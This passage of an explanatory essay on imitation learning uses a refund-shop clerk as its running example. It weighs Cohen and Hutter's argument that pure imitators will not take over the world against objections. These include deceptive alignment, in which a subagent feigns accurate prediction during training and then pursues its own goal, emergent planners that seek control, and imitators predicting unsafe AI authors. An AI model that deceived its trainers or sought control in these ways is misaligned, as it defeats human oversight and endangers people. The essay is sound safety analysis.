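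Reinforcement learning can replace the demonstrator with an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. This preserves faithfulness in outcome, but only for the outcomes the check measures. Running the code can reveal errors that an AI teacher and its pupil both miss, but it can't reveal that the check itself was badly chosen. If a shop rewards its refund agent whenever a customer stops complaining, the agent is rewarded even for refunds it shouldn't have given, and only someone who knows what refunds are for will object. If the shop's aims change, the check also stays the same until a person rewrites it.

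### Spending a few teacher steps well

When few good human demonstrators remain, developers can try to use less of their time. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) investigates how to do this, though with AI models as teachers. A student model first learns from the teacher's complete demonstrations. It then attempts each task alone until the teacher takes over at a random point. The researchers varied how many steps the teacher took before stopping. They then trained a new student on both the demonstrations and the takeovers, and compared it with students trained on a larger number of complete demonstrations.

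| Task | Steps per takeover | Gain over the best student trained on demonstrations alone | Saving in teacher cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions by searching Wikipedia | 2 | 0.5 points | 20% |
| Command-line coding | 3 | 5.4 points | 83% |
| Simulated household tasks | Until the task ended | 1.1 points (could be chance) | 5% |

The most striking result is in coding, where a student trained on 760 short takeovers and part of an initial set of 1,520 demonstrations beat students trained on up to 15,209 demonstrations. But the test had only 70 tasks, and the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 10.4 points. In the household tasks, stopping the teacher after five steps used 22 per cent fewer teacher tokens than letting it finish. The score was 1.8 points lower, which could be due to chance.

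Having the teacher take over for a single step usually wasn't enough. In coding, three steps gave a score 7.8 points higher than one and cost only 11 per cent more. One step may be too short to show how to recover from an error. Further steps also add little work, because the teacher has to process the whole history before it can take even one. The same would hold for a person. If the clerk needs five minutes to read a half-finished claim and ten seconds for each step, five steps take her only 13 per cent longer than one.

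Takeovers could also be too long. In the Wikipedia task, the researchers kept only takeovers that rescued a failed attempt, then cut everything after the teacher's third step. This removed only 1.6 per cent of the training data but raised accuracy by 0.3 points. They suspect that the teacher was also having trouble with the task when it took those later steps.

Calling the teacher only for tasks that the student had failed saved more, cutting the teacher's cost by 30 per cent in the Wikipedia task and 42 per cent in the household tasks compared with letting the teacher finish every attempt. Accuracy was about the same with the late steps removed. Reinforcement learning from checked answers also worked without further help from the teacher, but took four to six times as much computing as brief takeovers to reach the same accuracy in the Wikipedia task.

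Short takeovers mainly teach faithfulness in action, in the states where the student needs it. When the method keeps only successful takeovers, it also selects for outcome. The study covered one round of corrections and gives no rule for choosing the number of steps in advance. Its teachers also made mistakes. The teacher for household tasks, which was trained by reinforcement learning, solved 92.7 per cent of the training tasks.

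For the refund shop, the main difficulty is knowing which claims went wrong. A wrongful payment that nobody disputes looks like a success, so the clerk will never see it if the shop sends her only the failures. The shop would also have to send her claims chosen at random. If an error affects 1 per cent of claims, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one affected claim. If each claim takes 100 steps of ten seconds, she would need about 83 hours to settle all 300.

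She should settle these claims herself, without seeing the imitator's decisions. In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe how clinicians defer to an AI's suggestion even when it is wrong. They recommend regular work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well people do with and without it. In the shop, such work would also keep the clerk in practice, add fresh recordings and show whether her idea of a fair refund has changed. It would not reliably catch rare errors, because she would have to settle about 30,000 claims to have the same 95 per cent chance of seeing a mistake that affects one claim in 10,000.

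## The argument that a good copy of a human stays safe

The refund shop's imitator can overpay customers, offend them and report honest ones for fraud. Some AI researchers fear that an advanced AI system could take control of humanity and cause its extinction. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an agent trained only to imitate people would very probably not do this.

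Cohen and Hutter's claim is narrow. An imitator could cheat customers or help start a war without contradicting it, since people do both. The claim also covers only pure imitators, and developers train most current agents with reinforcement learning after imitation. Cohen and Hutter think reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term are dangerous, and they want regulators to restrict those agents without placing heavy burdens on imitators.

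### The premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction.
2. An imitator that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be easy to tell from a human.
3. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people well.
4. So it will very probably not do this.

Training pushes an imitator towards behaviour indistinguishable from a person's. Cohen and Hutter say that anyone who predicts a catastrophe must therefore show, step by step, how training would fail to produce that behaviour.

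No recording contains a real chance to take over the world, so training can't correct an imitator that would differ from people only when it had one, even though a takeover would be easy to recognise once it was under way. The argument therefore depends on whether an imitator that matches people in the recordings also resembles them in situations that weren't recorded.

### Unwilling or merely unable?

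Grilo (2024) posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter, Matthew, objected to the first premise. He argued that no human has taken control of humanity because no human has been able to, so we have "zero data" on what people would do with that much power. Grilo replied that people lose interest in more wealth as they get richer, so someone with $10 million has little reason to take big risks to turn it into $10 trillion. He added that people like to be praised, which requires other people to be alive. Matthew answered that he would be surprised if fewer than 10 per cent of people would take the $10 trillion without others' consent, assuming they could keep it and spend it.

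Both were confident that few people would want human extinction. Matthew agreed that imitators are probably safe, but his reason was that he doubted imitation would make them so powerful.

The historical half of the premise is therefore weak evidence about an imitator with more power than any person has had. The argument depends more on the other half, that very few people would accept extinction, which rests on a judgement about human character.

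Even if very few people would accept human extinction, the risk depends on whom the agents copy. Suppose one person in 10,000 would accept it. If a million agents copy a million people chosen at random, about 100 of the agents will share that attitude, and they would have to overcome the 999,900 that don't. If all million agents copy the same person, they will probably all share her attitude, whatever it is, so the choice of person matters much more.

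### A goal-seeking process inside the imitator

Most of the objections Cohen and Hutter discuss are to the premise that an advanced imitator will imitate well. A network trained to predict people might develop a *subagent*, their term for a process that pursues its own goal, and this subagent might take over the imitator's behaviour.

Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that an AI that only answers questions still "needs goals in order to decide how to think", for example when it chooses what to find out. In Cohen and Hutter's version of the argument, a network that predicts the clerk needs a subagent to decide which thoughts are worth pursuing. The subagent's goal is to predict accurately. It could predict more accurately if it controlled all the world's resources, so it tries to control them.

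Cohen and Hutter reply that an accurate prediction is a short-term goal, whereas taking over the world makes most sense for long-term goals. Their main reply is that the subagent would have no reason to look for a way to influence the outside world. To plan, it needs a model of what its choices do. In a narrow model, they affect only the current calculation, which ends when the prediction comes out. A wide model adds effects on the world outside the computer before then. Engineers build computers to prevent such effects, so the subagent has never observed one. Both models fit everything it has observed, but the wide model needs extra rules to describe effects that have never occurred, so a learner that prefers simple explanations will adopt the narrow one.

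Cohen and Hutter argue that the wide model needs an extra rule even if the network, in order to predict people well, already knows a great deal about the Earth, including the computer it runs on. They say that a description of the Earth covers only the choices the subagent really makes. To plan, the subagent must compare these with choices it does not make, and it needs the extra rule to work out what those would do.

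This reply is strongest when an imitator learns from fixed recordings, where its prediction about one claim never changes the next. It is weaker if the shop keeps testing new imitators on real customers and chooses the one with the lowest error, because that favours imitators that steer customers. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, assume that a pure predictor makes each prediction as accurate as it can and does not use early predictions to make later ones easier. Choosing imitators by their error in use would make that assumption less likely to hold.

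Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that because people plan, a good imitator should learn to plan in a similar way, but probably not exactly the same way. For instance, a person may look only a limited distance ahead, while the imitator learns to plan without that limit. Cohen and Hutter restate this argument in terms of simplicity. "Achieve X in the best possible way" is often simpler than "achieve X as a human would", so training may settle on the first. The best possible way may involve taking control of humanity to use every resource for X.

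They reply that the recordings would rule this out. The clerk spends two minutes on a £15 claim and goes home at five o'clock. A planner that would do anything to settle the claim correctly would predict neither. She may act optimally in a few kinds of case, but a model that uses a human planner for most claims and a perfect one for the rest is more complicated than a model that uses a human planner throughout. Nobody could assemble a training set of purely optimal actions either, because people generally can't recognise them.

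Krueger and Cohen had already discussed this in the comments on Cohen's forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019). Cohen argued that a Bayesian predictor would immediately reject any hypothesis under which people plan like world conquerors, since the people it observes never act that way. Krueger called this a very good argument but was thinking of neural networks, which may learn in jumps. A network might first discover planning in general and only later learn how people limit it, which would leave a dangerous period in between. Cohen and Hutter later answered a similar worry by arguing that an advanced training algorithm will probably make any small change that would improve the predictions.

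During that period, the network only predicts recorded actions, so it can do harm only if someone releases it too early or if it can somehow resist further training. A more lasting problem is that training teaches only the human limits that affected a recorded decision. The clerk had no access to the payroll, so her recordings do not show whether she would have raised her own pay. Krueger was unsure how serious this problem is and noted that the imitator's mistakes might be fairly harmless.

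In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a way a network might resist training, which they called *deceptive alignment*. Suppose a network contains a subagent whose goal is unrelated to predicting people. The subagent works out that it is in training, that a wrong prediction would change its parameters, and that it will later be able to act in the world. It therefore lets the network predict people accurately until training is over, and then pursues its own goal. The network's loss on the recordings can be as low as an honest imitator's.

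Cohen and Hutter point out that the 2019 paper claimed only that this might happen, and that its examples came from reinforcement learning. They also question whether an imitator's subagent would have the necessary beliefs. Training favours a subagent only for helping to predict people, which does not require it to know that the world continues after the next change to its parameters, or to regard a later version of the network as itself.

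Cohen and Hutter also doubt that the subagent could protect itself. Some part of the network has to work out what a human would do, and throughout training the subagent only lets that answer through. Its parameters would be more useful for something else, so training should gradually repurpose them. The subagent can only approve or spoil the answer, so it can't control how training adjusts its many parameters. It should fade even if it shares parameters with the part that imitates people. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to identify both pictures and music, then gets worse at music when trained only on pictures.

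They say the argument is not conclusive because it depends on the design of the network. It also has a gap, because training by gradient descent changes a parameter only if a small change to it would alter some training prediction. The gradient would therefore leave alone any part of the subagent that affected the output only after training. However, weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, would slowly erase such a part. The gradient also can't easily build a part that it can't remove, so the part would have to be left over from something that was once useful for prediction.

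The two sides now disagree less about pure imitators. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that pretraining a language model is relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive agent, and that tools for inspecting networks might address the remaining risk.

Cohen and Hutter answer the other three objections more briefly:

- Paul Christiano suggested in 2016 that a predictor might take seriously the idea that distant intelligent beings are broadcasting its data, and copy a "mistake" they had planted to gain influence over our world. Cohen and Hutter reply that an explanation without the beings is simpler, and Christiano considers the argument only possibly correct.
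- Gwern Branwen imagined in 2022 that an imitator might take its own text for the story of an AI that conquers the world, and continue the story. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author could not write a plan that would really work.
- Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that anything able to simulate human planning must itself contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that it needs to plan only as well as people do, and that nothing inside the imitator would carry out the plans.

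### When the imitated author may be an AI

The reply to Branwen assumes that the imitator is copying a human author, but Hubinger and colleagues explain why a language model might not be. They treat it as a model of the world that predicts what text its developers would have collected. A prompt is evidence that a certain piece of text exists, and the model continues that text according to who probably wrote it. If it infers that the author was an AI, it predicts what that AI would write. They say it is highly unsafe to ask for such predictions, because the predicted AI may have harmful aims.

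This can happen even if nobody asks for it. Suppose a user requests a document that solves a problem far beyond any living researcher. The model might assign a probability of one in a billion that a person wrote such a document, and one in a million that an advanced AI did. Once the prompt establishes that the document exists, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that an AI wrote it.

Small changes to a prompt can change what the model predicts. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, a research organisation, it wrote a report containing a supposed solution. They could not tell whether the report was the model's best attempt.

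Their proposed remedy is to have models predict people doing difficult work in a world without AI. The refund shop could easily do something similar, since all its recordings come from clerks. This is harder for language model developers, who often train on text from other models. To the extent that they do, Cohen and Hutter's conclusion does not apply to them, because an accurate imitator of an unsafe AI is also unsafe.

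### Many fast copies at once

In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen proposed using imitators to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. Developers would put a group of people in a house with a computer, show them images, videos and other material, and record what they typed in response. They would train an imitator on the recordings, stop training once they were satisfied, and run a great many copies, each much faster than a human thinks.

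At 50 times human speed, 100,000 copies would do about 13,700 years of work every day. Nobody in the house has worked alongside 99,999 copies of themselves or lived through 50 days for each day outside, so the recordings do not show how people would behave in those conditions, and nobody could check the copies against the real people. Commenters on the post also worried that people may not be safe in extreme circumstances, in which case a perfect copy wouldn't be either.

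Rare errors also matter more when there are many copies. Suppose a copy has a one-in-a-billion chance each working day of doing something seriously unlike its demonstrator. No realistic test would reveal this, but 100,000 copies at that speed would complete about 1.8 billion working days in a year and probably produce about two such errors. The errors might not be independent, because an argument that misleads one copy may mislead all the others that read it.

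Christiano argues more generally in *Against mimicry* that when a system can't match its target exactly, the result depends on how it approximates the target. An imitator can have a low average error and still differ from its demonstrator in a dangerous way, and its errors can compound as it works, taking it further from the demonstrator. An imitator that asks for help when unsure would be safer in principle, but the people it asked would never have faced the situation either, and they could not keep up with 100,000 fast copies.

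Cohen gave several reasons to think moderate errors would not be catastrophic. Complete indifference to human life would be a very large error in a copy of a normal person. The people in charge could also give the copies tasks they could do and reward them for good work, so few would have reason to rebel.

These are reasonable grounds to doubt that the copies would seek human extinction. A random error is also far more likely to produce a useless plan than one that defeats all human opposition. But neither point is good evidence that 100,000 fast copies would have the same effects as 100,000 people, since no group of people that large has ever worked that fast.

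Another commenter thought dangerous AI might arrive before accurate imitators do, because an AI could learn to defeat people without fully modelling them, while a safe imitator would have to copy their values as well. Cohen replied that taking over the world would also require a good model of how people think strategically.

### Whether a copy must also learn

The people in the house would keep learning after the recording stopped. Most current AI systems lack *continual learning*, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as the ability to keep improving throughout a system's existence. To stay faithful to a person for years, an imitator seems to need to learn as she would.

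Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that imitation cannot, in practice, teach a model to keep learning. He imagines a transformer that watches another program learn the Atari game Breakout by trial and error over a million rounds. The transformer can learn to play as the program did at a given stage. But to imitate the program's improvement, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of changes to the program's parameters while its own parameters stayed fixed. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, because its candidate models would include the learning program itself. For a real system, Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out what the program would become is to run it. Developers who do that are using a different learning method from imitation.

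Byrnes applies this to a person called Joe. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today, and also Joe after a month of studying an established branch of mathematics, because it has already learned that branch from other people's writing. On this view, it can't imitate Joe spending years developing a field nobody has written about.

Commenters on LessWrong disagreed. One argued that a language model can keep learning without changing its parameters, by writing explanations for itself and building on them later. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then given several textbooks on the subject in its prompt. He predicted that it would fail at hard questions, because each new idea depends on earlier ones and the model has only a fixed number of layers in which to process them before it writes the next token.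 Its own notes would be as hard for it to use as the textbooks. The commenter replied that training could teach a model to write notes that its early layers can use quickly. According to Byrnes, nobody had run the experiment.

If Byrnes is right, a pure imitator of the refund clerk would remain as she was when the recordings ended. It might learn about a new consumer law from its prompt, but it would not gain the understanding she would have built up over several years of applying it. It would probably be safe in Cohen and Hutter's sense, but it would become steadily less useful.

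If he is wrong and an imitator can copy human learning, its values may change as it learns, as people's do. At 50 times human speed, a copy would live through 500 years of experience in a decade, and no one has lived long enough to show how a person's values would change over that time. Even if the shop knew exactly how the clerk learns, it would not know whether it would approve of the person she became.

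Developers who want an agent to improve for years may instead add rewards for good results. Cohen and Hutter's argument then no longer applies, because the agent's later behaviour doesn't come only from copying people. Keeping the agent close to the original imitator does not reliably solve this, as Cohen and colleagues showed with the teacher that learned to say nothing.
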